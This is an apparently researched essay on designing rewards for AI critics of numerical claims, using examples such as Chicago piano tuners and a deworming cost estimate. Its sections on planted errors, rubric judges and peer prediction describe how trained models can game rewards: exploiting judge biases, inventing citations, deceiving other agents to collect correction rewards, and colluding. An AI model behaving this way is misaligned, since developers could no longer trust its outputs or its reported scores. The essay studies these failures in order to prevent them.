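Suppose a critic believes there is a 70% chance that Chicago has fewer than 300 piano tuners. The Brier score penalises it by the squared difference between the probability it states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the critic believes *q* and states *p*, it expects a penalty of

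*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The critic can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and the other term is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the interval score for ranges.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a developer rewards the critic with the probability it gave to the true outcome. If the critic believes a claim is 70% likely to be true and reports a probability of *p*, its expected reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the equivalent score for quantities has the same fault.

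The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the true outcome. The expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For a quantity, the critic states a whole distribution, and the score is the logarithm of the distribution's height (its probability density) at the true value. If the distribution is a bell curve with centre *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the true value is *x*, the score is

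−ln *s* − ½ ln(2π) − (*x* − *m*)²/(2*s*²).

The first term rewards a narrow curve, and the last penalises a miss according to how many standard deviations it is from the centre.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities. It applies the Brier score to every possible threshold (fewer than 10 tuners, fewer than 300, and so on) and adds up the penalties. Gneiting and Raftery note that if the critic gives a single number instead of a distribution, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Both scores are proper, but only the CRPS gives a smaller penalty when an estimate is close to the answer.

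### Paying for improvement

An improvement reward is the score of the critic's estimate minus the score of the original claim. It comes from the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) introduced to get one forecast from a group of people. The group always has a current forecast, which anyone can replace. Once the answer is known, each person receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced.

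Honest forecasting is still the best strategy because nobody can change the forecast that came before theirs. Subtracting the previous forecast's score removes a fixed amount, so whatever maximised the original score still maximises the difference. Repeating the current forecast earns exactly zero, and making it worse earns a negative score.

The rewards for successive corrections also add up to the reward for the overall improvement. Suppose the true number of tuners is 150, one critic moves the estimate from 1,000 to 54, and another moves it from 54 to 120. Measured by absolute log error, the first critic receives 0.38 and the second 0.35. The total, 0.73, is what a single critic would have received for moving the estimate straight from 1,000 to 120. A developer can therefore reward critics for correcting other critics without rewarding the same progress twice.

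Subtracting the claim's score from the critic's makes no difference in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, if every reply contains a number. GRPO has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Every reply answers the same claim, so the claim's score cancels out. The subtraction does matter when some replies contain no number, because the developer has to choose a reward for them. If a number's reward were minus its absolute log error and a reply without a number received zero, a critic could never do better than to give no number. With an improvement reward, giving no number receives the same reward as accepting the claim, so a critic gives a number when it expects to be more accurate than the claimant.

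Dividing by the claim's error instead of subtracting it would spoil this. Suppose the claim is 1,000 and a critic assigns a 60% chance to the true number being 100 and a 40% chance to it being 500. An improvement reward based on log error favours answering 100. If the reward is instead the share of the claim's error that the critic removes, the expected reward is 7% for answering 100 and 58% for answering 500. If the truth is 500, the claim is off by only a factor of two, so dividing by its error heavily penalises an answer of 100, which is off by a factor of five. Gneiting and Raftery report that weather forecasters use ratios of this kind, called skill scores, and that these scores are generally improper.

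An improvement reward also trains the critic to use the claim as evidence, since the best answer usually combines the claim with what the critic knows. This conflicts with the advice to have one copy of the model estimate without seeing the claim. A developer can do both by scoring the blind estimate on its own and applying the improvement reward to the critic's final recommended number.

### Scoring the piano tuners

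If Chicago again has 150 piano tuners, replacing 1,000 with 54 earns the critic 0.38 on absolute log error. For the other scores, we treat both estimates as bell curves on the base-10 logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the claim and 0.5 for the critic. The claimant is then about 68% confident that the number is between 500 and 2,000, and the critic that it is between 17 and 171. The table also gives the critic's reward if the true number is 350.

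| Score | Claim, if the truth is 150 | Critic, if the truth is 150 | Critic's reward if the truth is 150 | Critic's reward if the truth is 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute log error (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.39 | −0.25 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −3.49 | −0.62 | 2.87 | −0.67 |

The logarithmic gain of 2.87 means that the critic's curve is about 18 times as high at 150 as the claimant's. The claim misses by 2.7 of its own standard deviations, and the critic's estimate misses by 0.9 of its own. Squaring and halving these distances gives penalties of 3.77 and 0.39. The claimant's narrower curve offsets 0.51 of the difference. If the claim had been as wide as the critic's estimate, the gain would have been 0.96, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from the claimant's overconfidence in giving such a narrow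 interval.

Many real claims have no interval, so the developer has to invent one. The interval's width doesn't affect which estimate is best for the critic, but a very narrow interval would make almost any reply to a wrong claim score better than silence. Using absolute log error avoids the need to invent an interval, but it gives the critic no reason to state its uncertainty honestly.

### Training a model to state its confidence

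The clearest evidence that language models can learn from proper scores comes from questions with short answers. Developers usually give a reasoning model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence in each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

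With only a Brier penalty, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. If correctness is also rewarded, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average when the model states its confidence honestly, so it always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score doesn't work in place of the Brier penalty, because the model would do better with a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence than with an honest attempt that had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

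Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 trivia questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect when it lacked evidence. A critic must do something similar when an input is missing. The table compares RLCR with three baselines. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

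| Method | Accuracy on HotPotQA | Calibration error on HotPotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

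RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotPotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the model trained for correctness to consider its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. In mathematics, RLCR cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, though a separate confidence model did equally well. On unfamiliar tests, RLCR's error was still 0.21, which is large enough that a critic could report 80% confidence and be right 59% of the time.

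Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to several answers at once in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The model gives three different answers, each with a confidence, and the Brier penalty is the average over the three. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical diagnosis, the reduced HotPotQA questions and short programming tasks.

In diagnosis, the model found an average of 0.77 correct conditions per set of three, compared with 0.65 when the single-answer RLCR model answered three times. Its top answer was correct less often than the single-answer model's in diagnosis (43% against 55%) but more often in programming (48% against 27%). The Brier penalty reduced the calibration error for whole sets from 0.13 to 0.02 in diagnosis and from 0.44 to 0.26 in programming.

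The method worked less well on HotPotQA, where the error for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A critic that listed 54, 150 and 350 as possible numbers of tuners could make the same mistake. Using ranges that cover every possibility avoids this mistake, because their probabilities should add up to 100%.

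### Training on quantities

Few published experiments reward models for estimating continuous quantities. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a language model predicts how fast a piece of code will run on a graphics chip by assigning probabilities to eight speed ranges. The researchers can then run the code and measure its speed. One of their rewards gives a point for choosing the right range and adds a version of the CRPS, so that a near miss is penalized less than a guess that is far off. A critic's estimates could use the same design, with ranges such as 10–30 and 30–100 tuners.

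*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) describes a method that needs no ranges chosen in advance. A language model writes a number digit by digit, and the method combines the digits' probabilities to find the probability that the whole number lies between two limits. Developers can then train on the logarithmic score or the CRPS without having the model write out sample answers. The method suits official statistics, which are often rounded. If a count of 350 is correct to the nearest ten, the method rewards the model for the probability it gave to values from 345 to 355. It scores only the number, so a developer would still need another way to train the reasoning that leads to it.

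### Training on forecasts

More work exists on forecasts of yes-or-no events. Turtel and colleagues, some of whom work at the forecasting company Lightning Rod Labs, trained a 14-billion-parameter model using the Brier score as the reward. They used 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions that the company generated automatically. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

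If this model had criticised the market's prices by replacing them with its own forecasts, its improvement reward would have averaged −0.039. But its forecasts did contain information that the prices didn't reflect. In a simulation, it bet one share on every question in the direction of its disagreement with the market and made $52. This profit implies that moving each price five percentage points towards the model's forecast would have improved the market's score from 0.151 to about 0.148. A critic that is worse than the claimant overall can therefore still earn a positive reward by making small corrections.

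Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news as well as to forecast. Many of their questions had several possible outcomes, for which Brier scores run from 0 to 2. On events from March to May 2026, training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the model before training.

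Both groups found that the training method can undo the effect of a proper score. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 20%. Their Brier scores differ about four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the model learns only a quarter as much as it should from the times the event happens. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the training then pushes the forecast towards 6%, and keeps lowering it after it gets there.

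Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. A model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The share fell to 7.9% for a model trained without the division, though that model sometimes wrote gibberish. A developer training a critic on any proper score should skip the division, which is an easy fix.

### Easy targets and planted errors

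A critic that always knew the truth would earn 2 points of log error for correcting a claim wrong by a factor of 100, but only 0.3 for one wrong by a factor of two. If it can choose its claims, it will look for wildly wrong ones. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the total payment depends only on the starting and final forecasts, so a critic can earn more when the starting forecast is worse. The developer should therefore assign the claims and compare critics only on the same ones. Within a single document, though, readers often want the critic to correct the biggest error, unless that number doesn't affect the conclusion.

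A critic rewarded only for improvement earns nothing when it accepts a correct claim. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models that revise their answers after seeing each other's. It gives half the reward for improvement and half for the quality of the final answer, so a critic that correctly leaves a number alone earns something. The total reward equals the final score minus half of the starting score, so honesty is still optimal.

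A developer may also want to train the claims' author along with the critic, perhaps as two roles of one model. The author could then learn to write 1,000 when it could have given the correct answer, 150, so that the critic earns 0.82 for correcting it. If the author earns its own score and the critic earns the improvement, their rewards add up to the score of the critic's number, and planting an error doesn't raise the total. But if the critic's reward counts double, or the author is rewarded for something other than accuracy, planted errors can increase the total reward. It is safest to leave the author untrained, or to train it only on its own accuracy.

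A critic that replies more than once can also gain by misleading the author. It might give a bad estimate, let the author adopt it, and then collect a reward for correcting it. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) shows that when experts make predictions in turn and are paid by proper scoring rules, they often do best by withholding information or deceiving each other. It mainly recommends shrinking the reward over time, so that experts lose more than they gain by waiting. Allowing a critic only one estimate per claim is simpler.

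### Extreme scores

The logarithmic score has no lower limit. If the critic had given 54 tuners with a standard deviation of only 0.05, its score at a true value of 150 would have been −37. That one reply could outweigh dozens of good ones in training. The same reply's CRPS would have been 0.42, slightly less than its log error.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provided Ye and colleagues' questions, limits the penalty by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Ye and colleagues point out that this floor makes the score no longer exactly proper. A model that estimates a 0.05% chance for an outcome is not penalized for reporting zero and adding the 0.05% to the other outcomes. The distortion is small unless the developer cares about rare disasters.

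The logarithmic score for a quantity has no upper limit. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which only certain values were possible, and the score rewarded entrants for putting artificially tall spikes on them. A critic could do the same with round numbers, since many official counts end in zero. Scoring the probability the critic gives to a rounded range prevents this, as does using the CRPS. For most critics, the CRPS on a logarithmic scale is probably the best choice, because it rewards honest uncertainty without letting a few replies dominate.

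### Right numbers for bad reasons

None of these scores depend on how the critic got its number. It could reach 150 tuners from the worksheet's figures of 1 family in 5 with a piano and 1,000 tunings a year per tuner, or from 1 household in 20 and 360 tunings a year. At least one of these calculations has offsetting errors, but both would earn the same reward. A critic could also remember the answer and make up steps that lead to it.

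Turtel and colleagues deducted points when a reply didn't explain its answer, but an explanation can still be wrong. A survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalise what happened. Repeating the test on many questions helps, because bad reasoning leads to the right answer less often than good reasoning does, but it doesn't help a reader check a single estimate.

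A developer can check some of the steps. A program can confirm that the stated inputs produce the stated answer, and it can score inputs with known values, such as the population of Chicago, the same way as the final number. With a spoiled calculation, the developer also knows which input to look for. Guesses about inputs without known values, such as piano ownership, remain hard to score.

### When the true value never arrives

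Hanson's scheme assumes that people can eventually verify the answer with little controversy. Many disputed numbers don't meet this condition. After three surveys, nobody knows whether the gains from deworming fade, and GiveWell's revised estimate can't serve as the known answer because it came from one of the parties to the dispute. A policy's effect has a true value, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

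A developer could train a critic on quantities with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to other questions. RLCR provides some evidence that it might, since training on trivia roughly halved calibration error on six other tests compared with a reward for correctness alone. But those tests also had answer keys, and most of their questions were about facts or mathematics. A critic trained on piano tuners and election results might learn to calculate carefully and admit uncertainty, but it would get little practice in judging whether a study's groups were comparable. To train that judgment directly, a developer would need a reward that doesn't depend on the true value.

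## Rewarding a critique by the revision it produces or by a judge

When nobody knows the true value, a developer can show the critique to the model that wrote the original answer, let that model revise, and reward the critic if the revision is better. The developer still needs a way to judge which version is better, but doesn't have to grade the critique itself.

### Paying for better revisions

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* calls its version of this reward Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). A critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the author model writes five revisions from each critique. A judge model compares every revision with the original twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour one position. In each comparison, the revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The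 critique's reward is the average of these ten scores.

The experiment trained five small critics on dialogue, summarising, question answering, mathematics and programming. The mathematics and programming problems and many of the questions had checkable answers, but RCO used answer keys only for testing. During training, the judge model Qwen2.5-72B compared the revisions in every task, so the judge could reward a wrong answer that looked better than the original. The table shows how often the answers were correct when the critic was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

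| Critic | Competition mathematics (MATH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 17.1% | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| Untrained | 25.4% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Trained on preferences between critiques | 21.9% | 60.8% | 39.0% |
| Trained with RCO | 32.3% | 71.0% | 41.1% |

On 40 question-answering items, human raters preferred the critiques from preference training to RCO's (40% to 32.5%), but they preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques (47.5% to 37.5%). Forty items are too few to be confident of either difference.

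RCO's reward ignores the size of an improvement. If the judge prefers an estimate of 900 piano tuners to one of 1,000, a critique that caused this small change gets the same reward as one that brought the estimate down to 150. The reward also encourages unnecessary changes. A critique that leaves a correct answer alone gets only 0.5, the score for a tie, while one that leads to a cosmetic change the judge prefers gets 1.

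### Critics that can't tell right answers from wrong ones

An answer key removes the judge's mistakes, but Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding critics only for revisions still worked poorly. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K with three rewards. One was for a correct revision, and another was for improvement, measured by subtracting the original answer's correctness from the revision's. Both made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones.

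The remaining reward was 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revision was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive, as expected from these values. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that an answer is right, and that an author asked to change it fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils half of the right ones. Asking for a change then gives an average reward of 0.18, and leaving the answer alone gives 0.16. If the reward were 1 for any correct revision, asking for a change would give 0.5 and leaving the answer alone 0.8.

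The two cautious rewards failed even though they gave the critic the right incentive. Xi and colleagues found that the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other. They therefore added a first stage of training, in which the critic earns 1 for correctly saying whether the original answer is right. In the second stage, it earns a reward for correct revisions and a smaller one for correct verdicts, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

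They trained on three sets of mathematics questions and tested on two more, all with answer keys. The table gives the results on MATH for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Critic | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts on the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded only for revisions (the earlier method CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
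| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The first stage may matter less than it seems from these numbers. With the 3-billion-parameter critic, skipping that stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%, though part of the drop could be luck. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.3%. Strong authors also gained little from a weak critic. When the 7-billion-parameter critic advised an author ten times its size, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3%.

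Xi and colleagues also tried their method on summaries of news articles, which have no answer key. A reward model scored each summary, and the critic had to state a quality score from 1 to 10. Its verdict reward was

max(0, 1 − |error|/δ),

where the error is the gap between the critic's score and the reward model's, and δ is the largest error that earns anything. This has the same form as the realFP score for Fermi estimates, so a developer could use it for competing estimates by measuring the error in orders of magnitude. Training reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 points to 0.98. The revised summaries improved too, but the same reward model judged them, so some of the improvement may only reflect its tastes.

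A revision reward doesn't particularly favour competing estimates. If a critic writes "check how many homes have a piano" and the author looks it up and corrects the figure, the critic earns the full reward without calculating anything. The critic has a reason to supply a number only when the author wouldn't otherwise find a good one.

### The deworming critique under both rewards

The deworming dispute shows how far a revision reward and an improvement reward can differ. GiveWell had put the income benefit at 0.115, its critics recalculated it as 0.047, and GiveWell then revised it to 0.104. Relative to the revised figure, the original has a log error of 0.04 and the critics' figure has a log error of −0.34. An improvement reward based on absolute log error would therefore be −0.30, even though the critique caused the revision. If a judge preferred GiveWell's new version, RCO would have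 given the critique the full reward of 1.

However, the rewards depend on the true value, which is not the same as the revised figure. The table scores both changes by absolute log error.

| If the true total is | Reward for the critics' 0.047 | Reward for GiveWell's revision to 0.104 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| 0.104 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.078 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.047 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

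The critics' number was more accurate than GiveWell's original estimate if the true value is below about 0.074, and GiveWell's revised estimate was more accurate than its original if the true value is below about 0.109. If the true value is between those two thresholds, the critics improved GiveWell's estimate even though their own number was less accurate than the original.

If the true total is 0.047, the critics were exactly right, but a reward based on how much the author's number improved would give them only 0.04, because GiveWell changed its estimate so little. A revision reward therefore depends on how willing the author is to change its mind. It also depends on how well the critic gets the author's attention. A claimed cut of 60% prompted GiveWell to act, and the critics later lowered that figure to 10–30%. A critic rewarded only for revisions could learn to exaggerate.

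### A rubric for competing estimates

A developer can also have a judge model grade the critique against a rubric, a list of criteria to mark as met or unmet. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics for scientific reviews mostly don't cover a reviewer's own calculations, so the developer would need a new one. The table lists five draft criteria. For each, it shows how a critique of the claim of 1,000 piano tuners could meet the criterion without doing the work, and gives a check that would make this harder.

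| Item | Empty way to satisfy it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| States a figure | Halve the claim and answer 500 | Score the critic on claims with known answers |
| Shows its inputs with sources | Cite a real census page that doesn't mention pianos, or invent a survey | Open each source and look for the number |
| Names the assumption that drives the gap | Write "piano ownership" every time | Change that input and see how much of the gap closes |
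| Gives an interval | "Between 1 and 1,000,000" | Use the interval score on known answers |
| Runs when executed | Submit a program that only prints 54 | Change an input and see whether the answer changes |

Two of the checks need known answers, which the rubric was supposed to avoid. A program can do most of the others, but it can't check whether a source is good or whether the calculation leaves something out.

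### What happens when models train on rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that models learn to exploit rubrics, using medical and scientific questions. They trained a small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models check the judges' decisions. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

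About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. "Shows its inputs with sources" has two requirements, and a judge might give credit for inputs without sources, so splitting it into two criteria would be safer.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. When a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, three judge models using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% depended on the content being correct or on leaving something out. All five draft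 items above reward including something, and none deducts points for a wrong number.

Adding up the scores for each criterion can also hide a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited 300 medical answers before any training to see how the reward would change. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A critic of the piano claim could likewise mention churches, schools and self-employed tuners, leave out the estimate, and still get a higher reward.

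One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. In that experiment, grouping removed the gain from merely naming an item. A fuller version also gives no credit for a group if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care. This version raised the trained model's score from 26.0 to 36.8 on doctor-written criteria not used in training. The untrained model had scored 54.1, so training still made the model worse on those criteria, though its answers covered more of the usual rubric.

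Other remedies change the rubric. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), developers can repair faults in the rubric before training, or drop a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Neither would help much here if every criterion had the same weakness.

### Judges that like specific numbers

The judge may also favour critiques for reasons that aren't in the rubric. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, misleading detail overturned 75.1% of correct verdicts by Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge, but only 1.4% by Kimi K2 and 1.7% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are general-purpose models. General-purpose judges were usually harder to mislead, so a developer should probably start with one.

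Even a rate of 1.4% could grow during training, because the critic writes thousands of replies and repeats whatever scores well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased judges toward a feature such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. In the medical experiments, a model trained with a judge biased toward self-praise scored 36.1 on a health test, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without that bias.

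The model began exploiting a weakness sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. This took as few as 68 training steps for such features and as many as 478 for features that appeared mostly in bad answers. Good critiques of quantitative claims tend to contain specific numbers and citations, so a critic would probably learn to exploit a judge's bias toward them early in training.

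Testing a judge only for known weaknesses isn't enough. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for new ones and found between 14 and 48 in each of seven small judges. It counted any feature that raised a judge's error rate at all as a weakness, so some of these may be trivial. Adding the features to wrong answers raised the judges' error rate most in mathematics, by an average of 11.1 percentage points.

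In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a wrong answer says phones die if people charge them past 100%, and cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." This would satisfy a careless reading of the criterion "shows its inputs with sources". A judge with web search could look for the paper, but one that only reads the critique has to guess whether it exists.

### Scoring critics by what other critics say

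Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers, so it needs neither a known truth nor a competent judge. Economists devised it to get honest answers from crowds, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model, the expert, first estimates the probability that a second model will give a certain answer. It then reads a first model's answer and estimates the probability again. The first model earns

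log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer).

Suppose the expert gives a 10% chance that another critic will put the number of piano tuners between 50 and 60. After reading a calculation that arrives at 54, it raises this to 30%. If the other critic does answer in that range, the calculation receives a reward of ln 3, about 1.10. A remark that leaves the probability at 10% receives zero.

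Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. If the models start with different beliefs, the result still approximately holds when the group is large and varied enough.

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then used peer prediction with an expert of only 135 million parameters to make it truthful again. Peer prediction recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The researchers used the questions' answer keys only for testing.

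A critic trained this way has an incentive to say what it believes, but it may still be wrong, and errors that many models share are a particular problem. Suppose several critics are estimating how much concrete the world makes each year, and most of them give the figure for cement, about 4 billion tonnes, instead of the figure for concrete, about 28 billion. The expert gives a 20% chance that the next critic will answer 4 billion. A critic that answers 4 billion might raise this to 60% and earn 1.10, while one that correctly answers 28 billion might lower it to 10% and earn −0.69.

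The correct critic could do better by explaining the confusion, because the expert could then predict that others will make the same mistake. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that better-informed models can help predict the answers of worse-informed ones. But explaining the confusion only works if the critic knows about the mistake and the expert understands the explanation.

Language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Using models from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same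 provider. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes the chance that every model agrees on the same wrong answer as a floor on the error that no measure of agreement can detect.

Critics could also coordinate. If they all learned to answer with half the claimed number, an expert that hadn't read the claim could use each answer to predict the others well. Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't cover collusion. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to discouraging one model from lying than to deciding whether Chicago has 54 piano tuners or 350.

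### A proposal for a combined reward

The following reward is a proposal that combines these methods, and nobody has tested it. It starts with a stage like Critique-RL's, in which the critic learns to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. After that, a critique earns points as follows:

1. It earns 1 for a valid objection that matters, or for correctly accepting the claim, and 0 otherwise. This is a single score for the whole critique, however many objections it lists. For a planted error, a program can check whether the critique names it. Otherwise a judge has to decide.
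2. If the developer knows the true value, the critique also earns the improvement in CRPS (the continuous ranked probability score) on a logarithmic scale. A critique without a number gets 0 for this part.
3. If nobody knows the true value, an estimate earns a bonus of 0.25, but only if it passes every check together. The sources must contain the inputs, the program must respond to changes in them, and the critic must have changed any other inputs that depend on the one it disputes.

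Replies to the claim of 1,000 piano tuners would earn the following, with the same intervals as in the earlier scoring example.

| Reply | Objection | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most homes have no piano" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with an estimate of 54, if the truth is 150 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| The same, with an estimate of 54, if the truth is 350 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| "Chicagoans tune their own pianos", with no evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

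The claims still have to vary in the size and direction of their errors, or the critic could profit by always halving them.

The bonus is only 0.25 so that the checks need to catch just one invented number in five, as calculated earlier, provided that a critic caught inventing one scores zero. But such a small bonus also gives the critic little incentive to do a difficult calculation when "most homes have no piano" already gets the full point, so most of the incentive has to come from training on known answers.

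Some training methods would still discourage bare objections. Under GRPO, a reply that earns 1 becomes less likely if most of the other replies to the same claim earn 1.39. That is reasonable when a good estimate was possible. When it wasn't, as with the objection that the vitamin C study had left out the stage of the disease, the other replies should contain no well-founded estimates. The bare objection should then score at least as well as the others, provided the checks catch invented numbers.

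Under this proposal, the deworming critique would get a reward of 1, since its objection was valid and changed GiveWell's estimate. It shouldn't get the bonus, because the critics applied the decline without raising the starting value that came from the same surveys. If the judge missed that omission, the reward would be 1.25. Either reward is more sensible than −0.30 for a critique that GiveWell thought deserved a prize.

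A developer who tries this should regularly have judges who haven't seen the scoring rules compare critiques from the trained and untrained critics, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. If the reward keeps rising while those judges increasingly prefer the untrained critic, the developer should stop training and fix the reward.
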